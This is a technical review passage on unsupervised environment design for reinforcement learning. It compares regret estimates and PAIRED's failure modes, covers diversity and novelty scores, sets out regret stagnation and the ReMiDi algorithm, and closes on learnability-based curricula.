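The correlation study used a single student, trained in one environment on levels chosen by MaxMC. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on Minigrid with a student trained with SFL for only a quarter of a normal run. They sampled 5,000 random levels and ran the student for 2,000 steps on each. They were studying a new score, which multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns by a weight that favours levels with a near-average return. The score was highest at intermediate success rates. The formula nearly guarantees this, since the standard deviation of a success-or-failure outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. They drew no conclusion about MaxMC or PVL, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the JaxNav correlations.

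Another result from Monette and colleagues fits less well with the claim that the score is the main limitation. They report in a footnote, without figures, that replacing MaxMC with exact regret, which is available in Minigrid, did not improve PLR. But exact regret produced the most robust students on Minigrid, by the CVaR test, when they used it in their own method, NCC. NCC learns how often to train on each stored level and has an explicit incentive to spread training over many of them. PLR may be unable to make good use of an accurate score, in which case correcting the estimate would not be enough to fix PLR.

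*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which applies UED to tasks and levels together, compares the two common estimates. Students trained with MaxMC did significantly better than those trained with PVL, both in robust PLR and in two versions of ACCEL. One would not have predicted this from the JaxNav measurements, in which MaxMC correlated more strongly than PVL with success and not at all with learnability. The environments differ, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* says PVL may have needed more tuning, but a score's correlation with success in one environment still seems a poor guide to how well students learn with it in another.

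*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) cites the JaxNav finding as the reason for ranking levels by learnability in Craftax. An older experiment suggests some caution about ranking levels this way in new environments. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) replaced PLR's usual score with a measure of how widely returns vary on the same level. When the only outcomes are 0 and 1, the variance of returns is exactly $p(1-p)$, so this score is closely related to learnability. On Procgen, it raised test returns in some games and lowered them in others.

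## Why do generated curricula collapse onto degenerate or unsolvable levels?

PVL and MaxMC rank existing levels, whereas PAIRED's generator has to learn to build them. That learning can fail even when the score is a fair estimate of regret. The generator can end up producing only empty mazes or plain round tracks, from which the student learns almost nothing. Teachers without a trained generator can also get stuck on levels that are nearly all impossible or nearly all easy.

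### Exploiting the gap between two agents

PAIRED rewards its generator for the gap between the antagonist's return and the student's, so an easy level that the antagonist masters and the student fails gives the generator as much reward as a hard one.

Jiang and colleagues saw this problem in CarRacing, where the student earns 1,000 points for a full lap, spread along the track, and loses 0.1 points per time step. Over the 20 Formula One tracks, students trained with PAIRED averaged 19 points, compared with 341 for DR and 534 for robust PLR. On nine of the tracks, PAIRED's average was negative, so the student lost more to the time penalty than it earned by driving. PAIRED also failed on the original CarRacing tracks, which are simpler.

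*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) traces how the collapse develops. Early on, the generator finds tracks that favour the antagonist. Training on them steers the student towards a poor policy, and its returns level off below the antagonist's. After about two million steps the tracks become much simpler, but the antagonist still drives them well and the student still fails. The gap in returns stays wide, so the generator has no incentive to build anything else. After five million steps the student cannot drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drives easily, although both agents use the same algorithm and train on the same tracks.

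The regret estimate is not obviously at fault here. A student that cannot drive a round track has high true regret on it, so a more accurate estimate would not rule the track out. The student could eliminate this regret by driving as the antagonist does, and the equilibrium argument assumes that it will find such a policy. In practice, PPO did not recover from the poor policy it had already learned.

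In mazes, Jiang and colleagues instead saw a mild oscillation, which is closer to what the theory describes. The student caught up on the current layouts and the generator's reward fell, until the generator found new layouts that favoured the antagonist.

### Loss of variety

To place a wall, the generator assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of the 169 tiles and draws one. The entropy of these probabilities,

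$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

measures how varied its choices are. It is 5.1 when all 169 tiles are equally likely and 1.6 when the generator chooses evenly among only five.

As PPO reinforces the choices that were rewarded, the generator samples the alternatives less often. It therefore gets little evidence about them, even if the student has changed and they would now lead to higher reward. At an equilibrium of the regret game, the teacher may need to randomise over many different levels, which a low-entropy generator cannot do.

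Mediratta and colleagues found that the generator's entropy collapsed in the maze experiments before training ended. Its mazes became sparse and were often empty, although it had a budget of 25 walls in one experiment and 60 in another. The rules for building mazes may contribute, because placing a wall on an existing wall has no effect. A generator that makes 25 choices evenly among all 169 tiles will fill about 23 of them, but one that keeps choosing among the same five tiles can fill only those five. A student that trains in nearly empty rooms gets no practice at following corridors or backing out of dead ends.

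### One reward for a whole level

The generator gets a single reward, after both agents have played the finished maze. That reward does not show which wall placements mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

If 50 placements contribute equally and independently to the reward, each explains 2 per cent of the variation in reward and has a correlation of 0.14 with it, so the generator needs many mazes to tell a good placement from a bad one. Real mazes are harder to learn from because the effect of one wall depends on the others. A wall that would seal a corridor does nothing if the rest of the corridor is missing. Randomness in both agents' play adds noise, and because both keep learning, the same maze earns a different reward later in training.

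Mediratta and colleagues see delayed reward as one reason the generator explores poorly and its entropy collapses. But the delay cannot fully explain PAIRED's failures, because PAIRED fell further behind DR in CarRacing than in the mazes, even though the CarRacing generator makes only 12 choices per track. Mead and colleagues shorten the delay by building the level as the student explores it.

### Rewarding failure or avoiding it

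Minimax training, which rewards the teacher for low student returns, gets stuck on impossible levels because the student learns nothing from them and its return stays at zero. In Jiang and colleagues' 25-wall mazes, students trained this way averaged a test return of 0.0, compared with 0.4 for domain randomization.

Scores that depend on success avoid this problem but can shift the curriculum towards easy levels. If only success is rewarded, levels that no agent has solved score close to zero, so the teacher skips levels just beyond the student's ability and selects ones the student can already solve. The student improves on these, while the harder levels remain unsolved and keep their low scores. Editing levels does not necessarily help, because if an ACCEL edit makes a maze much harder, the student will probably fail it and the maze will score too low to enter the buffer.

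Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed a drift of this kind in BipedalWalker, a simulation in which a two-legged robot crosses terrain with stumps, pits and stairs. They graded the levels by features such as stump height and pit width, and found that ACCEL mainly replayed easy and moderate levels throughout training. They suggest, but did not test, that irreducible regret on easy levels could keep the curriculum there, which could happen even with exact regret. PVL's bias toward levels on which the student succeeds might produce the same pattern, although BipedalWalker gives frequent rewards, so even a failed attempt can earn a positive score.

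### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tested three changes to PAIRED. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Another was behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to imitate another agent's actions. At regular intervals, it adds a term to the student's PPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

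The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the antagonist's and is zero when they match. In one-way cloning the student imitates the antagonist, and in two-way cloning each imitates the other. The remaining change replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random edits but still used the gap between the two agents as the score.

The table gives average returns on the 20 Formula One tracks and average solve rates on 12 test mazes. The last two columns differ in how many walls the training mazes could contain.

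| Method | CarRacing return | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| PAIRED with bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| PAIRED with bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Random edits scored by PAIRED's gap | not tested | not tested | 0.50 |
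| Replay method | 531 (robust PLR) | 0.64 (robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus was the most effective single change. In CarRacing, Jiang and colleagues tried generator bonuses of 0 and 0.01 and chose 0, whereas Mediratta and colleagues used 0.1 for the generator and 0.05 for the agents. Part of PAIRED's poor record may therefore come from inadequate tuning. Because all three networks received the bonus, the results do not show how much of the gain came from more varied levels and how much from better exploration by the agents.

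The effect of cloning depended on the environment. With the entropy bonus in place, two-way cloning raised the CarRacing return from 498 to 641, about 20 per cent above robust PLR, while one-way cloning lowered it to 386. The 25-wall mazes showed the reverse, with one-way cloning improving results and two-way cloning worsening them. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents performed almost equally well in these sparse mazes, so the antagonist gained nothing from imitating the student. In principle, cloning can also deprive the generator of its training signal, because as the agents become more alike, the performance gap between them shrinks on every level, including those that neither can solve.

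Random edits remove the credit assignment problem, since no generator has to learn from a delayed reward. This raised the solve rate from 0.21 to 0.50, but the entropy bonus raised it about as much without removing the delay. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser makes only a marginal difference once the entropy bonus is well tuned. They also infer from ACCEL's better results that PVL selects levels better than PAIRED's gap does. The evidence for this is weak, because ACCEL's solve rate of 0.61 is only 0.11 higher than the 0.50, which has a standard error of 0.14.

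ACCEL's results varied by more than its lead over the best PAIRED variant. In another comparison, with ten runs instead of five, ACCEL solved 75% of attempts on the same 12 mazes. Random edits with one-way cloning solved 79%, but that method has no trained generator and is closer to ACCEL with a second agent than to PAIRED. A trained generator's clearest advantage is therefore in CarRacing. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings there using three of the 20 test tracks, but the advantage holds on most of the other 17.

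### Rewarding diversity and novelty

Replay methods can also lose variety. Two nearly identical mazes may both have high scores, but after training on one, the student has little to learn from the other. ACCEL is especially prone to this because it fills its buffer with slightly altered copies of existing levels.

Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, add a diversity score to robust PLR and call the result DIPLR. They compare levels by what the student does in them, since two mazes with different walls may still lead it through similar situations. The student plays each level, and DIPLR records the pairs of states and actions that occur. The distance between two levels is the Wasserstein distance between these records, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. A level's diversity score is its distance from the nearest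 other level in the buffer, so a near copy scores close to zero. DIPLR then mixes two replay probabilities,

$$P_{\text{replay}} = \rho\,P_D + (1-\rho)\,P_R ,$$

where $P_D$ favours diverse levels and $P_R$ favours levels with high PVL.

In Minigrid, DIPLR's aggregate score on unseen mazes was more than 20 per cent higher than robust PLR's. Li and colleagues also tested diversity alone by setting $\rho$ to 1, which removes PVL. This version matched or beat robust PLR in Minigrid and beat it in five of the six BipedalWalker tests. The result agrees with the JaxNav evidence that PVL is a poor guide to useful levels, although DIPLR worked best with both scores. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) describes a similar method that keeps a buffer of levels chosen for both learning potential and diversity.

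DIPLR's diversity score takes a lot of compute. A buffer of 4,000 levels contains about 8 million pairs to compare, and DIPLR reruns the student on the stored levels as the student's policy changes. Comparing methods after equal numbers of PPO updates leaves out this extra compute.

Teoh and colleagues object that DIPLR compares a level only with those currently in the buffer. A level can look new even if the student practised the same situations earlier on levels that have since left. Their method, CENIE, compares each level with the student's recent experience instead. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the state-action pairs from recent training. The novelty of a level with pairs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

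$$\text{Novelty} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t),$$

where $p$ is the probability density under the mixture. If every pair becomes ten times less likely, novelty rises by 2.3. CENIE keeps only a fixed window of recent experience, so situations the student has not met for a long time count as new again, which may help prevent forgetting. Like DIPLR, it combines the new score with a regret estimate when choosing which levels to replay.

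Adding CENIE to ACCEL improved results on all eight Minigrid test mazes, and adding it to robust PLR improved results on seven. Robust PLR solved less than 10 per cent of mazes measuring 51 by 51 tiles, which were far larger than any in training. With CENIE, it solved close to 50 per cent, about the same as ACCEL. In BipedalWalker, ACCEL with CENIE gradually replayed more of the challenging levels that ACCEL alone had neglected, and it did better on five of the six tests.

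The reason novelty helps is less certain. Teoh and colleagues projected the BipedalWalker state-action space onto two dimensions and measured how much of it each method covered. Adding CENIE raised coverage from 43 to 55 per cent for robust PLR and from 43 to 48 per cent for ACCEL. But ACCEL with CENIE performed best on the tests despite covering less than robust PLR with CENIE, so coverage alone does not predict how well a student will do.

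In CarRacing, the levels in CENIE's buffer had as much total regret as those in robust PLR's, or slightly more, even though CENIE weights regret less. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that novelty leads to levels with high learning potential. But they measured regret with PVL, and they note that value predictions are less reliable in rarely visited states, so the high scores could partly reflect prediction errors. Neither DIPLR nor CENIE checks that a level is solvable, so an impossible level can still earn a high diversity or novelty score if the student behaves unusually in it.

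### Rewarding the teacher for progress

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, return to a trained teacher but give it more information. Their method, SHED, tests the student on a fixed set of evaluation levels and gives the teacher the scores. The teacher then chooses the next training level, and its reward is the total change in the evaluation scores after the student trains on that level, minus a penalty if progress is uneven. A level that is impossible or already mastered should produce little progress and therefore little reward.

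Each choice requires a full round of student training. To need fewer of these rounds, SHED trains the teacher partly on simulated outcomes. It generates them with a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic data by removing noise step by step. The model predicts the student's next scores from its current scores and the chosen level. In tests on a lunar lander, BipedalWalker and mazes, SHED did better than baselines including PAIRED and ACCEL when the number of training levels was limited.

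SHED's theoretical argument that a finite set of evaluation levels can represent the student's ability assumes that small changes to a level cause small changes in performance. This is plausible when the change is to the height of a stump, but adding a single wall to a maze can make the goal unreachable.

### What replaying random levels avoids

Robust PLR has no generator to train, so there is no delayed reward for a generator to learn from and no generator entropy to collapse. PLR scores whole levels and can stop replaying one as soon as its score falls, whereas PAIRED's generator changes its policy through many small updates. Training also takes less time without an antagonist. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, 250 million steps took about 100 hours with PLR and 160 with PAIRED.

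Jiang and colleagues also combined the two approaches in REPAIRED. PAIRED's generator still builds the new levels, but both agents train only on levels replayed from their own buffers. In CarRacing this raised PAIRED's average from 19 to 293, so replay prevented much of the damage. Robust PLR scored 534 using random tracks, which suggests that the trained generator was a worse source of levels than random generation.

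They suggest that random search works because only a few features of a level affect regret much. Random sampling soon fails when many features must occur together. In a maze with 25 randomly placed walls, the chance that five particular tiles all contain walls is about 1 in 20,000. For ten particular tiles, it is about 1 in 1.2 billion. A million sampled mazes would include the five-wall structure about 50 times and almost certainly never include the ten-wall one. A structure that is equally useful in many positions would turn up more often, but each additional wall would still make it several times rarer.

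ACCEL can reach such structures by adding a few walls at a time, if the intermediate mazes score well enough to stay in the buffer. But random sampling is not always the limiting factor. CENIE improved results on the 51-by-51 mazes with the same random generator that robust PLR uses, so robust PLR had been failing to pick out useful levels it had already sampled.

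## What goes wrong when regret is measured exactly?

Poor regret estimates and badly trained generators explain many of UED's failures, but Beukman and colleagues show that UED can also fail when regret is measured exactly. The teacher may spend nearly all of training on levels where the student has nothing left to learn, while the student still performs poorly on other levels it could master. They call this *regret stagnation*.

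### Two mazes that look the same

In their main example, the student stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. The goal lies at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, but the student can't see it, so the two mazes look identical. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The best possible return on each maze is 1, because a policy that always turns left is optimal for the left-hand maze and one that always turns right is optimal for the other. If the student turns left with probability $q$, its regret is

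$$\text{Regret}_{\text{left}} = 2(1-q), \qquad \text{Regret}_{\text{right}} = 2q .$$

The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. The student reaches that minimum by tossing a coin ($q = 0.5$), and further training can't lower it. This remainder is called *irreducible regret* because no single policy can remove it.

Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Their regret is at most 0.9, even for a student that never solves one, so a teacher that maximises regret always prefers a T-maze. At equilibrium, the teacher never draws an ordinary maze and draws each T-maze half the time, because if it favoured one, the student could lower its average regret by turning the correct way for that maze more often.

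Stagnation can occur even if the ordinary mazes start out with higher regret than the T-mazes. If solving an ordinary maze earned 2, a student that always failed would have a regret of 2 there, and the teacher would choose these mazes first. Once the student solved them half the time, its regret on them would fall to 1.0, the same as on the T-mazes, and further improvement would not lower its maximum regret.

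### Why the rule accepts a bad policy

The minimax regret rule compares policies only by their largest regret, shown in the last column below.

| Policy | Left T-maze | Right T-maze | Ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, solves every ordinary maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, solves no ordinary maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Always turns left in T-mazes, solves every ordinary maze | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

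The first two policies are both minimax regret policies, although the second is useless outside the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues point out that chance and the network's initial weights usually determine which one training reaches. At equilibrium, the student never practises on the mazes where the two policies differ, so it has no reason to move from the second to the first. Dennis and colleagues' theorem about succeeding on every solvable level doesn't help, because it assumes that one policy can succeed on all of them.

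The loss is avoidable only if the student can tell the neglected levels apart from the ones with irreducible regret. Here it can, because an ordinary maze doesn't look like a T-maze. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different consequence of partial observability, in which a curriculum changes how often hidden features occur and the student learns the wrong probabilities for them.

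### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues propose applying the minimax regret rule repeatedly. The student first finds a minimax regret policy. It then keeps its behaviour fixed in the situations that the teacher's levels can produce, and applies the rule again to the remaining levels.

To make this precise, they define a *trajectory* $\tau$ as the sequence of observations and actions up to some point in an episode. A trajectory is *realisable* under a policy $\pi$ and a set of levels $\Theta'$ if following $\pi$ on some level in $\Theta'$ can produce it, and $\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')$ is the set of all such trajectories. In the *refined game*, the teacher may choose only levels outside $\Theta'$, and the student may choose only policies of the form

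$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta'), \\ \bar{\pi}(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is any policy at all.

Let $\pi_1$ and $\Lambda_1$ be the student's policy and the teacher's distribution over levels at an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game. Each later pair, $\pi_i$ and $\Lambda_i$, is an equilibrium of a refined game that starts from $\pi_{i-1}$ and excludes every level that an earlier teacher draws with positive probability. The process ends when the teachers' distributions together cover every level. The final policy is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* (BLP) policy. In the example, the first round fixes the student's random choice in the T-mazes. In the second round, the teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, and the student learns to solve them.

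Write $\Theta'_i$ for the levels set aside before round $i$. The refinement theorem states that every $\pi_i$ is still a minimax regret policy, that its regret on the levels in $\Theta'_i$ is the same as before, and that

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta \setminus \Theta'_i} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta \setminus \Theta'_i} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_{i-1}) .$$

The largest regret over all levels never rises. On the levels set aside, the student must act as before on every trajectory it meets, so its return there can't change. On the remaining levels, the refined game allows it to keep $\pi_{i-1}$, so its equilibrium policy can't have a higher maximum regret there.

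The theorem rules out deterioration but does not guarantee improvement, because its inequality allows equality. The earlier commitments can also hurt performance. If an ordinary maze opens with the same view as a T-maze, the student has to choose left or right with equal probability at the start, even if the ordinary maze always rewards a left turn.

A simpler repair would be to reapply minimax regret from every point in an episode, but Beukman and colleagues give a counterexample. A student in level A or level B receives a hint that is right 99 per cent of the time, then must bet $100 on which level it is in. If it follows the hint, it wins $98 on average in either level. The best policy for each level wins $100, so the regret is $2. After the hint arrives, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret does not depend on how probable each one is. A student that reapplies the rule at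 that point therefore ignores the hint and tosses a coin to choose. It wins nothing on average, so its regret for the whole game is $100. BLP avoids this because later rounds do not change behaviour that an earlier round has settled.

The word "Bayesian" refers to a further theorem that, on every realisable trajectory, a BLP policy acts as if it held some belief about which level it was in, updated that belief by Bayes' rule, and chose the best action under it. The belief comes from the teachers' distributions and need not match how often levels occur in deployment.

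### The ReMiDi algorithm

Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi) turns the definition into a training procedure. In each round, it does the following:

1. It creates a new teacher and a new policy.
2. The teacher picks a level. The student follows its earlier behaviour for as long as the trajectory is one that earlier rounds could have produced, and the new policy after that.
3. If the trajectory goes beyond what earlier rounds could have produced, the new teacher and policy update. Otherwise they don't.
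4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher and policy reach equilibrium. ReMiDi then stores both and begins the next round.

It stops when the teachers have covered every level, which in the worst case takes as many rounds as there are levels.

Running the full method on mazes is infeasible, so Beukman and colleagues tested a simplified version. It uses robust PLR as the teacher and gives each round its own buffer. A round ends after a fixed number of replays, when training is assumed to be close to equilibrium. In Minigrid, they used four buffers, switching to the next after 1,000 replays and using the last for the rest of training.

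To decide whether a new level belongs in the current buffer, the program repeats the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the new level if the observations from any earlier level match from start to finish, and accepts it if they match only partially. The student is a single neural network, which updates on the parts of a trajectory that earlier levels could not have produced. Since the same weights control its behaviour on every level, an update on an ordinary maze might also change what the student does in a T-maze. The guarantee that earlier regrets stay the same is therefore only approximate in the experiments.

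### Experiments with exact regret

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with standard teachers that also had exact regret, except in the robotics tests, where they approximated the best return.

In the simplest test, the student makes one choice between two actions in one of six levels. When each level had its own observation, the ordinary regret teacher brought regret to zero on all six. Beukman and colleagues then grouped the levels into three pairs, with the two levels in each pair indistinguishable to the student but having opposite correct actions. In one pair the rewards are 1 and −1, which leaves an irreducible regret of 1.0. In each of the other pairs, the rewards are ±0.7 in one level and ±0.1 in the other. The student does best in such a pair by choosing the correct action for the ±0.7 level seven times in eight, which brings the larger regret down to 0.175, but any regret up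 to 1.0 satisfies minimax regret. The ordinary teacher soon sampled only the ±1 pair, and the student never reached the lowest possible regret on the others. With ReMiDi, the student reached it on all three pairs. A stronger entropy bonus of the kind that helped PAIRED would keep the teacher sampling more widely, but Beukman and colleagues argue that the sampling would still be inefficient.

In the maze version, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes with 25 walls. The T-mazes had randomly varied borders, so no two in the buffer were identical, even though they all played the same way. Robust PLR ended up replaying T-mazes almost exclusively and did poorly on the standard test mazes. ReMiDi filled its first buffer with T-mazes, then rejected them and did better on those mazes.

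A second maze experiment blanked out the student's entire view in half of the levels. A student that sees nothing can't match a policy tailored to one particular maze, so regret on these levels stays high, and robust PLR trained almost entirely on them. The resulting student still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than one trained with ReMiDi. Searching a maze blind teaches the student something about mazes, unlike guessing which way to turn at a junction, so the damage from stagnation depends on how much the student can carry over from the levels it is stuck on.

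Nothing carries over in the lever game, where the student pulls one of 64 levers and only one is correct. In half the levels the student sees which lever it is, and the reward is 1 or −1. In the other half the answer is hidden, and the reward is 10 or −10. The best a student can do with a hidden answer is guess, so its expected return and regret are

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{64} - 10 \cdot \tfrac{63}{64} \approx -9.69, \qquad 10 - (-9.69) = 19.69 .$$

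On a visible level, even a student that always pulls the wrong lever has a regret of only 2. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on hidden levels, where it matched ReMiDi at about one success in 64. ReMiDi got every visible level right, while Robust PLR's choices on them were effectively random.

The tenfold reward makes the teacher's preference extreme, but minimax regret would require almost as little of the student without it. If the rewards on hidden levels were also 1 or −1, a student that guessed on them would have a regret of 1.97. A student that also ignored the visible answer and guessed on those levels would have the same regret there, so it would still satisfy minimax regret.

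The robotics experiments used four simulated bodies in Brax, a physics simulator. In one type of level, the robot has to walk forward while the teacher scales its actions up or down. In the other type, the robot must choose the sign of one of its actions with no information about which is correct, and it gains 10,000 if it is right and loses 10,000 if it is wrong. Guessing leaves a regret of about 10,000 on these levels, far more than a robot can lose by walking badly. The table gives the mean return over ten runs for walking without disturbances after training.

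| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Teacher that minimises return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues used the return of a policy trained without disturbances as the best return for walking. An error in that figure would hardly matter next to the 10,000 at stake in the guessing levels.

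None of these comparisons includes domain randomisation (DR). In the mazes and the lever game, half of all random levels were ordinary, so DR would have given the student regular practice on the levels that robust PLR neglected. The experiments show that exact regret can ruin a curriculum and that ReMiDi can fix it, but they don't show whether ReMiDi would beat random sampling in the same settings.

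### How common is stagnation?

Beukman and colleagues designed the tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this to some environments having no irreducible regret, because one policy can do well on every level, and to the usual regret estimates being inaccurate enough to make stagnation less of a problem. On this view, stagnation will matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

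How much the errors help depends on the estimate. In a T-maze, an accurate value function predicts 0. After the student's first correct guess, MaxMC is $1 - 0 = 1$, exactly the irreducible regret. PVL averages 0.5, compared with at most 0.225 for an ordinary maze worth 0.9 with accurate predictions and a single decision. Neither estimate would steer the teacher away from T-mazes. PAIRED's gap would if it compared average returns, because the antagonist also has to guess and the gap would be zero. But PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return, which brings the gap close to 1 again.

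ReMiDi's most practical limitation is that it needs a way to determine which trajectories each earlier level could have produced. In a deterministic simulator, it can do this by repeating the student's actions on stored levels. In a stochastic one, the same actions can lead to different observations, so Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of which trajectories are likely. The theory also assumes that each round reaches equilibrium, which may never happen in training.

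### Later work on irreducible regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how much irreducible regret weakens the minimax regret guarantee. Write $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average regret of policy $\pi$ when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. They split it into two parts:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \Big[\max_{\pi'} U_\Lambda(\pi') - U_\Lambda(\pi)\Big] + \min_{\pi'} G(\pi';\Lambda),$$

where $U_\Lambda$ is the average return. The bracket is the shortfall from the best single policy for that distribution, which training can remove. The last term is irreducible. They then define the *irreducible regret gap* of a deployment distribution as the minimax regret over all levels minus the irreducible regret of that distribution. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret earns an average return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ plus this gap of the best attainable.

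In the T-maze example, the minimax regret is 1.0. If deployment consists of the two T-mazes in equal numbers, its irreducible regret is also 1.0, so the gap between the two is zero and the guarantee holds in full. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, its irreducible regret is 0 and the gap is 1.0. The guarantee then allows a shortfall of 1.0 on mazes where the best return is 0.9, so the student could fail all of them without violating it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like BLP could address this. When the student observes the whole level, as in their task of finding cheese in a maze, the irreducible regret is zero and the problem does not arise.

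Monette and colleagues attribute regret stagnation to randomness as well as partial observability. In their example, returns can range up to 1 but the agent can't get above 0.7, which leaves a regret of 0.3. This is correct if some other policy would earn 1 on the level. If chance alone keeps every policy's average return at 0.7, the true regret is zero, although an estimate based on the best return so far, such as MaxMC, would still be positive.

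Some researchers cite stagnation as one reason to look beyond regret, and use scores based on learnability instead. These scores would help in the lever game, where a student that guesses the hidden answers has a learnability of only 0.015. They would not help in the T-mazes, where a student that tosses a coin solves each maze half the time. Its learnability is therefore 0.25, the highest possible, and stays there for the rest of training.

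### Reducible regret that is too hard to learn from

High regret can also be a poor guide when a single policy could remove all of it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, consider a chain of states in which the student can step forward or back and is rewarded only at the far end, with 1 for success and −1 for failure. Every chain is solvable, so the best return is always 1, and the teacher maximises regret by lengthening the chain to make success as unlikely as possible.

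Suppose each added state halves an untrained student's chance of reaching the end. With five states, it succeeds once in 32 attempts and its regret is 1.94. With 20 states, it succeeds about once in a million attempts and its regret is 2.00. The teacher chooses the longer chain because its regret is 0.06 higher, although the student will almost never see the reward it needs to learn from. Gur and colleagues conclude that such a teacher may slow learning more than domain randomisation would. This example lacks the speed bonus that Dennis and colleagues rely on to make the teacher start with easy levels.

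Their own method, CoDE, pays the generator for matching difficulty to ability. It builds tasks such as web forms from small components, and part of the generator's reward is

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[R > \beta] - \mathbb{1}[R < \delta]\big)\,\frac{N}{N_{\max}},$$

where $R$ is the return of the best agent in a small population, $N$ is the number of components, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are thresholds for success and failure. Adding components pays off if at least one agent succeeds and costs the generator if all of them fail. The rest of its reward is a regret estimate, the best agent's average return minus the population's.

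On a version of Minigrid with subtasks such as finding keys and unlocking doors, CoDE solved 45 per cent of tasks and PAIRED solved 16 per cent. On five kinds of simulated web page, such as logins and flight bookings, CoDE solved between 92 and 98 per cent and PAIRED between 6 and 20 per cent. These results support rewarding suitable difficulty, but they don't test the chain argument directly. In the Minigrid tasks, often no agent earned any reward, so PAIRED's regret estimate was zero and its generator had no signal. Exact regret would have been high in those cases and would have given the generator a strong signal towards harder tasks.

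The evidence on exact regret is mixed. The JaxNav oracle matched SFL, but it gave top priority to levels the student had never solved. CoDE's remedy needs a usable measure of difficulty, and Gur and colleagues caution that counting components may not always provide one. Their preliminary tests also suggest that the remedy does not suit open-ended tasks with no goal state.

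## Does training on partly solved levels work better?

A teacher can score a level by learnability, $p(1-p)$, just by measuring the student's success rate $p$. But solvable levels that the student has never solved then score zero, even though they have the highest regret. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a student learns from levels at different success rates.

### Why p(1-p)?

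Rutherford and colleagues give an informal argument for the formula. On each attempt, the student has probability $p$ of succeeding and so having a success to learn from, and its success rate can rise by at most $1-p$. The product, $p(1-p)$, is a rough expected improvement. It is 0.09 both on a level the student solves nine times in ten, where there is little left to gain, and on a level it solves once in ten, where most attempts fail. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the student solves the level half the time.

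The formula is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. A success lies $1-p$ above the average result and a failure lies $p$ below it, so the average squared distance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

High variance means the student solves the level on some attempts and fails on others. The update can then compare these attempts and make the actions that led to success more likely.

### Expected progress in ProCuRL

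*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives the score from a model of learning. In the model, a student chooses between two actions, one that reaches the goal with probability $p^*$ and one that never does. If the student picks the useful action with probability $q$, its success rate is $p = p^* q$.

The student learns by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient rule that here changes the policy only after a success. Each success raises the student's preference for the useful action by $\eta(1-q)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and lowers its preference for the other action by the same amount. Its distance from the best policy's parameters therefore shrinks by $2\eta(1-q)$. Successes occur with probability $p$, so the expected progress from one attempt is

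$$2\eta\,p\,(1-q) = 2\eta\,p\left(1-\frac{p}{p^*}\right).$$

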